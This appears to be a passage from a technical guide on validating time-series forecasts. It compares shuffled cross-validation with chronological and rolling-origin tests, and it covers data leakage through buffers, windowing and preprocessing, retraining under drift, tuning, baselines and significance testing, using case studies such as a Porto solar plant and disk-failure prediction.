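The real data were 62 series of 949 to 3,000 values, including river flows, air pollution, electricity use and share prices. A statistical test classed 31 as stationary after trends were removed. On these, shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank, followed by repeated hold-outs. On the 31 non-stationary series, the single and repeated hold-outs did best, and shuffled cross-validation was among the worst. Over all 62, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the chronological schemes tended to overestimate it.

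The good result for shuffling is fragile. Nine of the 31 stationary series are share prices of aerospace companies over the same four years, so they are far from independent. In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) enlarged the collection to 174 series and found that shuffled cross-validation became the worst scheme overall. They recommend contiguous blocks for stationary series and repeated hold-outs for non-stationary ones. The theorem requires uncorrelated errors as well as stationarity, which may be one reason shuffling did worse than blocks.

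### How much drift it takes

Real series differ in many ways at once, so they cannot show how much drift cross-validation tolerates. Schnaubelt simulated autoregressions with up to five lags in which one property changed over time. From the first 8,000 of each series' 10,000 values, he used eight validation schemes to estimate a model's error on the last 2,000. He repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of change.

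The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the estimated R² and the actual one, for linear regression. Both rolling-origin columns use ten origins.

| What changes | Shuffled | Contiguous blocks | Rolling origin, next block | Rolling origin, all later data | Final 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in a cycle | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
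| Coefficients shrink steadily by 10% | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| Coefficients wander at random | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.097 |
| Mean level jumps | 0.161 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.104 |

When the process generating the series doesn't change, cross-validation estimates forecasting error clearly better than a single final block does, but only very slightly better than a rolling-origin test. Most objections to chronological testing are objections to relying on one test period.

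Cross-validation also did well when the coefficients followed a cycle, because the future then resembles parts of the past. It did worst when the coefficients shrank or drifted irregularly. In those cases, splitting the data into contiguous blocks was only slightly better than shuffling, because both methods draw training and test data from the whole record and give old behaviour as much weight as recent behaviour.

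Jumps in the mean mainly distort estimates from shuffled splits, probably in part because R² depends on how spread out the test readings are. A shuffled test set contains readings from every level the series has had, so they vary more than the readings in one block, and the same errors produce a higher R².

Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a first-order autoregression. Leaving out a term for curvature in the drift, it is

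$$R^2 \approx \phi_{\text{test}}^2 - (\phi_{\text{test}}-\phi_{\text{train}})^2 - \frac{1-\phi_{\text{train}}^2}{n}$$

where $\phi_{\text{train}}$ and $\phi_{\text{test}}$ are the coefficients in the two periods and $n$ is the number of training values. The squared difference is the cost of learning an outdated relation, and the last term is the cost of having limited data. Cross-validation keeps the last term small by training on more data, whereas a rolling-origin test trains on data closer to the values it predicts.

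If the coefficient is 0.50 in training and 0.45 in the test period, this drift lowers R² by 0.0025 because the fitted relation is outdated. Limited data lower it by the same amount when $n$ is 300, and with more data, drift has the larger effect. Both effects are small compared with the fall in the first term, from 0.25 to about 0.20, which occurs because the series itself has become harder to predict. No test on earlier data can show that fall in full. In the simulations with steadily shrinking coefficients, every scheme overstated R² on average: shuffling by 0.032, contiguous blocks by 0.030, the rolling-origin test on the next block by 0.018 and the test on the final 10% by 0.008.

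Schnaubelt then varied the speed of this decline. With 10,000 values, cross-validation and rolling-origin tests were about equally accurate when the coefficients shrank by less than roughly 6% over the record. Rolling-origin tests were most accurate between 6% and 18%, and testing on the final block was most accurate beyond 18%. With the decline fixed at 10%, cross-validation was best for records shorter than about 2,000 values, and testing on the final block was best for very long ones. These thresholds are a poor guide to other records because they apply to one model and one kind of drift, and because an analyst seldom knows how fast the coefficients are changing.

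The same study tried the schemes on shares in the S&P 500 index between 1990 and 2015. Each of 1,000 trials used about five years of daily data for 250 randomly chosen companies. The models used a share's past returns to predict whether it would do better than that day's median. Shuffled cross-validation had the largest errors for all three types of model. For a random forest, it overstated accuracy by 0.89 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for contiguous blocks and 0.17 for a rolling-origin test on all later data. Models for this task typically reach an accuracy of about 54%, four points better than guessing, so an error of 0.89 points is more than a fifth of the apparent advantage.

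### Choosing between models

A cross-validation scheme can give biased error estimates for every model and still rank the models correctly. If shuffling lowers each model's estimated error by 10%, the best model still has the lowest estimate. How reliably the scheme identifies the best model depends on whether the bias differs between models and how much the estimates vary by chance.

Cerqueira and colleagues tested this on 3,111 series, most of them daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. They used ten schemes to choose among 50 autoregressive models, including random forests, neural networks and linear regressions, for one-step forecasts. They applied each scheme to the first 70% of a series, then compared the chosen model's RMSE on the last 30% with that of the best available model. The table shows how much higher the chosen model's RMSE was, as a median over the series.

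| Scheme | All 3,111 series | 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling origin in blocks | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Contiguous blocks | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Contiguous blocks with buffers | 0.30% | 1.28% |
| Shuffled | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Repeated hold-outs | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Single hold-out | 0.58% | 2.25% |

No scheme picked the best model more than 10% of the time, although random choice would have done so only 2% of the time. A wrong choice usually made little difference because many of the models were nearly as good as one another. The schemes also differed little compared with the variation between series, except that the single hold-out, the simplest chronological test, was clearly the worst. Shuffled cross-validation was close to the best, even though it had been the worst scheme for estimating error on the 174 series, which are included here.

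This experiment is good evidence that an analyst can use cross-validation to choose the number of lags or the settings of an autoregressive model. All 50 models used past values of the series as input, so they had little opportunity to interpolate. The evidence does not extend to comparisons in which some models benefit more than others from nearby training data, as the icebreaker's models did.

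## Building a chronological test step by step

A chronological test reproduces the forecasts that a model would have made if it had been in use during the test period. Most of the work lies in keeping track of what was known when. The steps, in order, are:

1. Write down the horizon, how often forecasts go out and how often someone will retrain the model.
2. Reserve a final period and leave it untouched.
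3. Place the forecast origins at the moments when forecasts would really go out.
4. Choose a training window that expands with each retraining or one that slides forward at a fixed length.
5. Leave a buffer, so that no training label runs past the moment of training.
6. Fit the scaling, the filling of gaps and the selection of features on past data only, and refit them at each retraining.
7. Tune the model on origins that come before the final period.
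8. Run the final period once.

In pseudocode:

```
settings = tune(data that had arrived before the final period)

for each origin t in the final period:
    if t is a retraining date (the first origin always is):
        rows  = training rows whose labels had arrived by t
        prep  = fit scaling, gap filling and feature selection on rows
        model = fit(prep(rows), settings)
    x = inputs that had arrived by t
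    save model.predict(prep(x)), with t and the target time

compare the saved forecasts with the measured values, once
```

Each value in the dataset needs two dates, the time it describes and the time it became available, because a forecast may use only values that had arrived when it was made. Many datasets store only the time each value describes.

### A calendar for a solar plant

Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, tested forecasts for a small solar plant in Porto, Portugal, using hourly output from 28 April 2013 to 28 June 2016. Each forecast uses the weather forecast that starts from midnight on one day to predict the plant's output for every hour of the next day, so the horizon runs from about 24 to 48 hours. They trained on data up to June 2015 and tested on the following year.

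The calendar below uses their dates and monthly retraining. The tuning periods and exact cut-off days are one way of filling in the details.

| Dates | Use |
|---|---|
| May 2013 to June 2014 | Training only |
| July 2014 to June 2015 | Tuning, in four forward tests of three months, each after training on everything before it |
| July 2015 to June 2016 | Final period, with a new model each month |

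| Retraining (midnight at the start of) | Newest training example | First forecast from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2015 | Issued 29 June, for 30 June | Issued 1 July, for 2 July |
| 1 August 2015 | Issued 30 July, for 31 July | Issued 1 August, for 2 August |
| 1 June 2016 | Issued 30 May, for 31 May | Issued 1 June, for 2 June |

At midnight on 1 July, nobody knows the plant's output for 1 July, so the example issued on 30 June has no label yet and cannot go into training. Over the final period, the 12 fitted models together produce about 360 daily forecasts.

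A full year is worth reserving for testing if the record is long enough. For one of Khan and colleagues' best models, RMSE divided by the plant's capacity was 13.0% in May 2016 and 9.1% in June 2016, so testing on May alone would have made the model look considerably worse than testing on June alone.

They also scored the same model, a random forest variant called Extra Trees, in four ways. Shuffled tenfold cross-validation gave an error of 11.02%. Cross-validation that kept whole days together gave 11.61%, a single date cut gave 11.69%, and a rolling-origin test with monthly retraining gave 11.63%. Shuffling therefore understated the error by 5–6% in relative terms, while the other three methods differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The gap is small at this plant because most of the model's skill comes from the weather forecast and little from the plant's own recent output.

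The forecast origins in the test should be as frequent as in real use and fall at the same time of day. Every week, a model at the bank ING forecasts computer load for two weeks, so each hour gets two forecasts, one from each of the two preceding weeks. A test with one long forecast would mix very different tasks. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that recent readings may matter most one step ahead, and trend and season 400 steps ahead.

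They recommend an expanding training window for short series. A sliding window drops the oldest data, which can help a machine-learning model that treats all its training rows alike. It makes little difference to methods such as exponential smoothing, which already give old readings hardly any weight. One can also start with an expanding window and switch to a sliding one when there is enough data. For the solar plant, a sliding window shorter than a year would be a poor choice, because every model's training data would lack some season.

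### How wide the buffer should be

Suppose an example's inputs come from a feature window of length $w$ that ends at the forecast origin. Its label starts at a horizon of $h$ and covers a stretch of length $\ell$, and the measurements take a further $d$ to arrive. When an analyst retrains the model, the newest usable example has its origin at least

$$b = h + \ell + d$$

earlier. This much buffer is compulsory, because with anything less the training labels contain values that nobody had yet. A wider buffer of $b + w$ also keeps the feature windows of the test examples clear of the training labels.

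| Task | $h$ | $\ell$ | $w$ | Compulsory buffer | With no shared readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar output for the whole of the next day | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Disk errors in the next week | 0 | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| Share return over the next 20 trading days | 0 | 20 days | 60 days | 20 days | 80 days |

The table assumes that data arrive without delay. The disk task comes from *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021), which uses one week of a disk's readings to predict whether the disk will develop errors in the following week. The share task is invented.

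Delays in receiving data affect both the labels and the inputs. If the solar plant's meter readings arrived three days late, the newest training example on 1 July would be the forecast issued on 26 June for 27 June. The latest complete day of output available as an input to the 1 July forecast would also be 27 June, instead of 30 June.

The wider buffer is usually unnecessary in a forward test. A forecaster on 1 July has the readings for 30 June, so using them as inputs is not leakage, even though they are also training labels. Leaving them out of training means the model learns from older data than it would in use. For the share model, the wider buffer would discard the latest 80 trading days of examples, nearly four months. That is only worth doing if the aim is to show skill on data that share nothing with the training set.

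The number of inputs can be a poor guide to $w$. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (Popa, Basu and Wells, 2026) describes models whose inputs are $k$ past readings, $s$ steps apart, so the window reaches back $(k-1)s$ steps. In an hourly series, eight readings taken a day apart reach back 168 steps, or one week.

A buffer between training and test does not make the test forecasts independent of one another. Popa and colleagues derive results for independent data and then ask when these also hold for a time series. Their argument holds only if the forecast windows are well separated, and daily forecasts with overlapping windows don't meet this condition. The overlap matters for the significance tests discussed later.

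#### Purging and embargo

In finance, Marcos López de Prado developed a form of cross-validation in 2017 for labels that depend on future prices. *Purging* removes training examples whose labels overlap in time with those of the test set. An *embargo* removes more training data just after each test block, because markets can react slowly to events.

Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 trading days, the test block runs from day 501 to day 600, and each label is the return over the next 20 days. The labels of the last 19 examples before the block and the first 19 after it share at least one day's return with a test label, so purging removes these 38 examples from the training set. A 5% embargo removes the 50 days after the block, 19 of which purging has already removed.

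These tools are for cross-validation, where the training data continue after the test block. A chronological test has no later training data, so it needs purging at the start of the test period but no embargo. Purging and an embargo do not turn cross-validation into forecasting, because the model still trains on data from after the test block, which in the example are days 651 to 1,000.

The same is true of a more elaborate version, combinatorial purged cross-validation, which might divide the record into six groups and test on every possible pair, giving 15 splits. People like it because a rolling-origin test follows only one path through history, which may have been a lucky one. But all the training data comes before the test data in only one of the 15 splits, the one that tests on the last two groups.

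### Windows that cross the boundary

Many forecasting models train on rows that each contain a window of past readings and a target. It is convenient to cut the whole record into such rows and split them afterwards. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how this affects the scores of an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

Their data were 1,462 daily mean temperatures from January 2013 to April 2017. In the version they call leaky, they cut the windows first and then split the rows. In the clean version, they split the record first and then cut windows separately within each part. They tried an 80:20 split and a 70:10:20 split with a validation set in the middle, both in time order, as well as ten contiguous folds. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows how much lower the RMSE was in the leaky version,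 in per cent.

| Days in window | Lag step | 80:20 | 70:10:20 | Ten folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2 | −2.5 | 1.6 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 20.5 |

Albelali and Ahmed treat a larger lag step as a longer horizon. They conclude that tenfold cross-validation is the most vulnerable, especially at longer lags, and that small windows increase the risk. The figures support the conclusion about tenfold cross-validation but don't show a steady effect of window size, since the gap was larger for the seven-day window than for the three-day one.

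The small effect for the 80:20 split is expected. With a ten-day window and a one-day horizon, the first ten test rows take some inputs from the training period, but a real forecaster would have those readings too. No training row contains a test reading, so no test data leaks into training.

With ten folds, the ten training rows just after a test block have test readings among their inputs. But it is hard to see how ten rows out of about 1,300 could alone lower the RMSE by a fifth. Oddly, the leaky version had a lower error at a lag of two (1.68 °C) than at a lag of one (1.86 °C), although predicting at a lag of two is harder. The ten clean runs at a lag of two varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.47. The two versions are also scored on slightly different days, because the clean one uses the first days of each fold only as inputs. The experiment is decent evidence that the order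 of operations can affect a score, but it is only weak evidence of the size of the effect.

Even the clean tenfold test measures interpolation in nine of its ten folds.

Albelali and Ahmed recommend always splitting the series before cutting it into windows. This is safe, but it discards the first test forecasts because their inputs fall before the test period. Here it discards ten days. For a model that uses the value from a year earlier, it would discard the whole first year of the test period.

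Checking dates is more precise. A training row can stay if its label was complete at the time of training, and a test row may use inputs from as far back as the model needs. This check also finds a leak that occurs in a simple date split. Suppose each row of an hourly series has the next 24 hours as its target. If an analyst builds the rows first and then splits them in time order, the targets of the last 23 training rows overlap with the target of the first test row.

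### Scaling, filling gaps and choosing features

The mean and standard deviation used for scaling must come from the training rows, and so must anything else a processing step learns from the data. Hewamalage and colleagues list smoothing and decomposition among the steps that leak when applied to the whole series before the split. A centred seven-day average, for example, includes values from the next three days. They also warn about features that describe a whole series, such as the strength of its seasonality. An analyst has to recalculate these from past data each time the forecast origin moves, which can take a lot of computing.

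When a test uses many series, they all need the same cut-off date. If a model trains on one shop's sales up to June 2020 and an analyst tests it on another shop's sales from March 2020, the training data already contain the pandemic's effect. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this can easily happen in forecasting competitions such as M4, where the series do not line up in time.

Filling gaps can leak future data into the test. Drawing a straight line across a gap uses the reading after it, which may not exist yet at the forecast origin. Carrying the last value forward is cruder but possible in real time. Khan and colleagues left gaps in the output unfilled, because scoring a model on filled values rewards it for reproducing the filling rule.

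They also dropped rows that lacked recent output after an outage. This is reasonable for training but less so for testing, since the operator would still want a forecast on those days. Their final year has 3,609 scored daytime hours, while the sun is above the horizon for about 4,400 hours a year. The score therefore excludes nearly a fifth of daytime hours, and it would be useful to know how a fallback forecast did on them.

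Feature selection should also exclude the final period. If someone picks the ten inputs that correlate best with the target over the full record, the choice depends partly on data from the final period, even if the model never trains on those data.

### Inputs that nobody has yet

A model may pass every check on its training data and still use inputs that don't yet exist at the forecast origin. Weather is the most common such input, and the icebreaker's speed through the water was another.

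Khan and colleagues separate forecasts from what they call estimates, which use the weather at a given hour to calculate the output at the same hour. Estimates are useful for filling gaps in a record or spotting a faulty panel, but not for planning the next day. Some of the same researchers made estimates of this kind in an earlier study of a plant in Malaysia. Measured sunlight explains most of a solar plant's output, so a test that uses it can give a very high score.

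The Porto test used archived weather forecasts, so its results include the effect of weather-forecast errors, which a test with measured weather would have hidden. The error was 10.3% of capacity in clear hours and 14.6% in overcast ones. In overcast hours, the model predicted 1.65 kW too much on average, for a plant of about 16 kW. Part of this bias comes from sorting the hours by how much power the plant actually produced. Another part comes from cloud that the weather forecast missed, which no model can correct for at the forecast origin.

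The archive has to contain forecasts with the right lead time. A weather forecast made six hours before the target hour does not yet exist when a day-ahead model makes its prediction. If possible, the model should also be trained on archived forecasts, so that it can learn their usual errors, which it can't learn from measured weather alone.

Time stamps can cause subtler errors because data sources define them differently. A plant may record the average over the hour ending at each stamp, in local time, while the weather forecast gives the value at the stamp, in UTC. In Porto, averaging the forecast values at the start and end of each hour raised their correlation with the plant's output from 0.889 to 0.912. If misreading the stamps shifts the plant's recent output by an hour, a test of one-hour forecasts can include the value to be predicted among the model's inputs.

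#### Revised figures

Statistical offices publish a first estimate of a country's economic output soon after the quarter ends and then revise it, sometimes for years. A database downloaded today contains the revised figures, so a model tested on them gets more accurate inputs than a forecaster had at the time. Meter readings and sensor data are often corrected too. To avoid this problem, the analyst can keep every version of a figure with its publication date and give the model the version that was current at each forecast origin. If no one saved the old versions, the analyst can at least leave out the inputs that change most and see how much the score depends on them.

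The same choice arises for the target. Forecasting the first published figure is a different task from forecasting the final one, and the test report should state which was forecast.

#### Late labels

Labels that arrive late can bias the training data as well as shorten them. Lyu and colleagues predicted which computing jobs would fail in a 29-day record from a Google cluster. They removed all jobs that started on the last day. Failed jobs tend to end sooner than successful ones, so many of that day's successful jobs were still running when the record stopped and had no outcome. The failure rate among the jobs that did have an outcome was much higher than usual.

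The same problem occurs at every retraining date, not just at the end of the record. On any given morning, the previous evening's jobs with known outcomes include too many failures. The analyst should therefore choose a delay long enough for nearly all outcomes to be known, and leave out every more recent example, even if its outcome is already known.

The model uses measurements from a job's first five minutes, so its forecast origin is five minutes after the start, and it cannot predict failures that happen before then. A later study, *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025), removed jobs that finished in under five minutes, many of which had failed straight away.

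### Retraining when the data drift

A test can give a fitted model new information by feeding it the latest readings as inputs or by refitting it. Hewamalage and colleagues, following Tashman, call the first updating and the second recalibration. Machine-learning models usually get new inputs at every forecast origin but are refitted only occasionally. The test should follow the schedule that operators can maintain, because a score from daily refitting is a poor guide to how a model will perform when it goes a year without refitting.

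The 2021 study by Lyu and colleagues is a useful early comparison. It covers the Google jobs and a year of daily hard drive readings from the storage company Backblaze. Both datasets change over time. For example, the monthly rate of disk errors fell from 0.19% to 0.02% during 2015.

They first compared random splits with splits by date, using 70% of the data for training. The AUC averaged 0.98 for jobs and 0.99 for disks with random splits, and 0.94 and 0.91 with splits by date. They also retrained a random forest before each of thousands of test predictions, using all the data available by then. On the job data, random splits still scored higher than this, although a real forecaster could not have had more data.

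Then they held out the second half of each record and tested how well validation scores from the first half predicted performance on the second. For a tuned random forest on the disk data, random validation gave an AUC of 0.986, but the model scored 0.923 on the later half. Validation by date gave 0.934, and the model scored 0.927.

To test retraining, they compared a fixed model, trained on the first half, with one refitted every day (for jobs) or every month (for disks) on a sliding window of the same length. On the second test day, a tuned decision tree for job failures had an AUC of 0.90 with or without refitting. By the last day, the fixed tree had fallen to 0.83, while the refitted one was still at 0.90. On the job data, refitting raised the AUC by an average of 0.04 for the decision tree with its original settings, but by only 0.01 for a support vector machine, another common type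 of classifier.

More frequent retraining helped some models more than others. On the disk data, a decision tree scored 0.84 when it was never refitted, 0.85 with two fits over the second half of the year, and 0.88 with twelve. For a neural network, going from two fits to twelve raised the AUC by less than 1% and took 5.6 times as much computing. For a random forest, computing time rose by a factor of only 1.8.

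Their evidence for drift itself is less convincing. They trained a model on each period and compared its error in the next period with its cross-validated error in the period it was trained on. For the random forest, the difference was significant on 19 of 27 days. But cross-validation within a day measures interpolation, so some of the difference may have appeared even without drift.

#### Retraining only when something changes

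*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) studies ING's model of computer load, using 16 hourly series of processor and memory use from eight machines over about nine months. ING refits each model every month. The paper compares this schedule with refitting only when a drift detector raises an alarm. The detector compares features of the latest two weeks, such as variance and autocorrelation, with those of an eight-week reference period.

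The detector cut the number of refits by 50% to 67%. Compared with monthly refitting, accuracy was better for seven series, worse for eight and equal for one. Most of the differences were under 6%, but the error for one machine's memory use was 19% higher. That machine's load changed often and briefly, and the detector missed some of the changes because, after each alarm, it can't raise another until it has collected a new reference period.

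If operators will use a detector to decide when to refit the model, the test should include it. ING checks for alarms at the end of each week, partly because someone has to inspect a new model before it goes live. A test that refits the model at the moment of the alarm would overstate the model's skill.

As an alternative to refitting, Lyu and colleagues (2025) kept the old models and chose among them for each new period. Selection methods that favoured models from nearby periods tended to do best and could beat regular retraining. All the methods fell short of always picking the best old model, which is only a theoretical limit because it requires knowing the future.

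Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried to build a model for the future from past ones, by averaging their parameters or extending the trend in them. Their tasks involved news, academic papers and images rather than numerical series. No method consistently beat simply using the latest model, so the latest model is a sensible baseline for any such scheme. On the Porto data, even monthly retraining helped little, lowering the error only from 11.69% to 11.63%.

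### Tuning inside the past

The analyst cannot use the final period to choose the model's settings, and there is no agreed way to choose them from the earlier data. The obvious method is to run a smaller version of the final test within the training period. The analyst holds out the latest part of that period, trains the model on the rest with different settings, and keeps the settings that give the best predictions for the held-out part.

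This respects time order, but it has two weaknesses. First, the held-out period may be unusual. In the solar calendar, a validation set of April to June 2015 would favour settings that suit spring. Second, the model cannot train on the newest data while the analyst is choosing settings, and under drift these data are the most like the future.

There is some evidence that a validation set split off by date is not always best. In the experiment on 3,111 series, selecting models on a single hold-out led to worse choices than any other scheme. For the icebreaker, whose models use a table of inputs under drift, tuning on forward tests was no more reliable than tuning on blocks. This is only one ship, but it gives no reason to insist on forward tests for tuning.

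Choosing between types of model is riskier than tuning one, because a validation scheme can be more biased for some types than for others. In a study by Lyu and colleagues, random validation overestimated the AUC for every type of model, and on both datasets the overestimate was largest for single decision trees. Random validation would therefore have favoured trees over models that did just as well on later data.

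A reasonable compromise is to average the results of several forward tests spread over the year, as in the solar calendar. Khan and colleagues tuned 11 models on four time-ordered folds. Most software for automatic model selection shuffles the data unless the user changes the default, so its settings need checking.

Once the settings are fixed, the analyst refits the model on all the data up to the retraining date. For the random forest on the disk data, the validation score from a split by date was within about 0.02 of the refitted model's later AUC, while the score from a random split was off by 0.08. Some settings can't be carried over directly to the refit. For example, many models stop training when their error on a validation set stops falling, but the refit has no validation set. One solution is to reuse the typical number of training rounds from the tuning folds.

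If operators will repeat the tuning at each retraining, the test should repeat it too, using only the data available at each retraining date. This can take a lot of computing time. At ING, the tuning search covers only a few settings because so little time is available.

Tuning can also leak information from the future unnoticed. Madaan and colleagues criticise earlier work on adapting models over time for using labelled data from the future period to choose settings. The models were not trained on those labels, but their settings depended on them.

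The final period can become a tuning set in the same way. Khan and colleagues report every model's error on the final year, and the best seven lie between 11.61% and 11.82%. If someone now picks the best model and quotes 11.61% as its expected error, the figure is slightly too low, because that model came first partly by luck. The bias is small here because the errors are so close, but it grows with the number of candidates and the amount of chance in the scores. It is cleaner to choose one model beforehand and report the others as comparisons.

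Sometimes the final run exposes a plain mistake, such as a timestamp that is off by an hour. The analyst should correct it and run the test again, but report both runs. If the correction came from looking at the final period's errors, that period is no longer untouched, and the next few months of data will make a better test.

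## Scoring forecasts over several periods

A rolling-origin test produces a list of errors, each with a forecast origin, a horizon and a date. To claim skill, the analyst needs a baseline to compare these errors with and some idea of how much the result would differ in other periods.

### Baselines that a forecaster could have used

The last value is a strong baseline for series that behave like a random walk, as is the value one season earlier for strongly seasonal series. The long-run average is hard to beat at horizons so long that the latest reading is no longer relevant. Hewamalage and colleagues complain that papers at leading AI conferences, including some prize-winning ones, use misleading benchmarks, such as non-seasonal models for long-range forecasts of seasonal series.

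A baseline must follow the same rule as the model and use only data available at the forecast origin. This is easy to get wrong with seasonal baselines. At the solar plant in Porto, the forecast issued at midnight at the start of 1 July covers 2 July. The same hour one day earlier falls on 1 July, which has not happened yet, so the baseline has to use 30 June. For a season of $m$ steps, the general rule is

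$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_{t+h-m\lceil h/m\rceil}$$

where $\lceil h/m\rceil$ is the horizon in seasons, rounded up.

The long-run average must come from readings before the origin. After a sudden change in level it is a poor forecast, because it still includes all the old readings, so even a poor model can beat it. If the final reading before the origin is a glitch, the last-value baseline repeats it over the whole horizon. It is therefore worth computing several baselines and using the tuning periods to pick the strongest one for each horizon.

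### A skill score at three horizons

Suppose the reservoir has ten years of daily readings, and an analyst tests a model on forecasts made every day for one more year. The RMSEs in this invented example are in degrees Celsius.

| Horizon | Model | Last value | Same date last year | Average for the date | Skill against the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.55 | 0.50 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −0.10 |
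| 7 days | 1.05 | 1.40 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 28 days | 1.35 | 3.60 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.10 |

At seven days, the skill is 1 − 1.05/1.40 = 0.25. At one day, the model is worse than repeating yesterday's reading, which a single score for all horizons would not show. At 28 days, its skill is above 0.6 against the last value but only 0.10 against the average for the date, which is a much better forecast than the last value. Last year's reading is a worse forecast than the average because it includes that year's random deviation.

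Some popular measures divide by the wrong baseline for long horizons. The mean absolute scaled error divides by the average error of one-step, last-value forecasts in the training data, and people usually read a result above one as a failure. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that forecasts several steps ahead often score far above one simply because one-step forecasts are easier. In the reservoir example, the equivalent calculation with RMSE gives 1.35/0.50 = 2.7 at 28 days, even though the model beats every baseline at that horizon.

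In the icebreaker study, for example, the physics formula makes a good baseline because its three coefficients come from the training data. On the last fifth of the record, with GPS speed only, ridge regression had an RMSE skill of 0.24 against this baseline, the best tuned version of XGBoost had −0.05, and the random forest with default settings had −1.18.

The skill score also depends on how the analyst combines periods. For example, a model might have an RMSE of 0.6 in a calm month, when the baseline has 0.5, and 2.4 in a stormy month, when the baseline has 3.0. The monthly skills are −0.20 and 0.20, which average to zero. If the analyst pools the squared errors of both months first, the skill is 0.19, because the stormy month contributes most of the squared error. Pooling is the better choice if it is the large errors that cost money. Reporting each month's skill as well shows that the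 model did worse than the baseline in the calm month.

### Why R² misleads across periods

$R^2$ divides the squared error by the variance of the test period, so it can fall sharply when conditions are steady, even if the forecasts are more accurate. From a reported RMSE and $R^2$ one can recover the spread of the target:

$$s = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

Chittamuru and colleagues, for example, ran a third test besides those on five contiguous blocks and the forward tests. They cut the training period into three blocks, trained on the first 90% of each and tested on the rest. Each of these test stretches holds about 29 hours of cruising, compared with a week in the five-block test. The table shows XGBoost's results with both speed signals, in litres per hour.

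| Test | RMSE | R² | Implied standard deviation of fuel flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stretches at the end of three blocks | 59.1 | 0.01 | 59 |
| Five contiguous blocks | 71.9 | 0.75 | 144 |
| Forward tests | 85.8 | 0.67 | 150 |

XGBoost had its smallest errors on the short test stretches, where its $R^2$ was close to zero. The ship's fuel flow varied less than half as much there as in the longer tests, so a flat line at the average already fit well. These estimates of variation are approximate because they are inferred from averages over test stretches, and $R^2$ varied widely between the three short ones.

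The validation scheme only partly explains the negative scores on these short stretches. Even the physics formula averaged an $R^2$ of −2.78 on them, and Chittamuru and colleagues take this as proof that the scheme is responsible and not the models. But with GPS speed only, ridge regression's forecasts were also less accurate on the short stretches, with an average RMSE of 157 compared with 98 on the five longer blocks, perhaps because it had less varied training data.

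Replacing the test-period mean with the training mean makes $R^2$ a true skill score against a long-run average, but the score still depends on the period. Suppose the fuel flow in a short stretch has a standard deviation of 59 litres per hour and a mean 100 litres per hour above the training mean. A model with an RMSE of 59 litres per hour has an $R^2$ of zero by the usual formula and 0.74 by the revised one. Most of that 0.74 comes from predicting that the ship would burn more fuel than before.

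Chittamuru and colleagues prefer to report the share of predictions within 15% of the measured value. This measure is easy to understand and does not depend on the variance of the test period, but it is affected by the level of fuel consumption, because the 15% margin is 45 litres per hour when the engines burn 300 and 135 when they burn 900.

### How many independent observations there are

The last fifth of the icebreaker's record has about 777,000 readings, but they come from only nine days of cruising. If a model overestimates fuel use at noon, it will almost certainly do so one second later. For errors whose autocorrelation shrinks by a factor $\rho$ with each step, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average is roughly

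$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.999 from one second to the next, the 777,000 readings are equivalent to about 390 independent ones. If it is 0.9999, they are equivalent to about 39. Treating every reading as independent would make the standard error about 45 times too small in the first case and 141 times in the second.

For some questions the number is even smaller. The ship's draft never changed during the test period, so the test has only one observation of how well a model performs under different loads.

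*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* provides some direct evidence from adverts. It corrects predicted click probabilities with data from the hours just before each test day. Corrections fitted to about 93,000 adverts from a single hour brought almost no average improvement. The same number of adverts spread over 12 hours brought 88% of the extra improvement that came from using all 1.9 million adverts in those 12 hours. One explanation in the study is that how much one can learn about the day's average error depends on the number of distinct hours rather than the number of adverts. The longer span also covers more times of day, which could have helped for other reasons.

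### Testing whether one model is better

Two models' errors on the same data tend to rise and fall together, so it is best to compare them through the difference in their squared errors at each time:

$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$$

Here $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ are the errors of the first and second model at time $t$. If the average of $d_t$ is positive, the second model did better. The tests below differ in how they allow for autocorrelation in $d_t$.

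#### Averages over blocks

Chittamuru and colleagues divided the icebreaker's test period into 100 contiguous blocks, each containing a little over two hours of cruising, and averaged $d_t$ within each block. They applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 100 averages. The test ranks the averages by absolute value and compares the sum of the ranks for the positive averages with the sum for the negative ones. It assumes that the blocks are independent and that, if neither model is better, the averages are distributed symmetrically around zero. It does not require a normal distribution.

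Ridge had lower average errors than the random forest and XGBoost in all 18 comparisons, which covered three sets of speed inputs and three ways of tuning. In each comparison, its error was lower in 62 to 77 of the 100 blocks. All 18 results were significant after a correction for all 27 tests.

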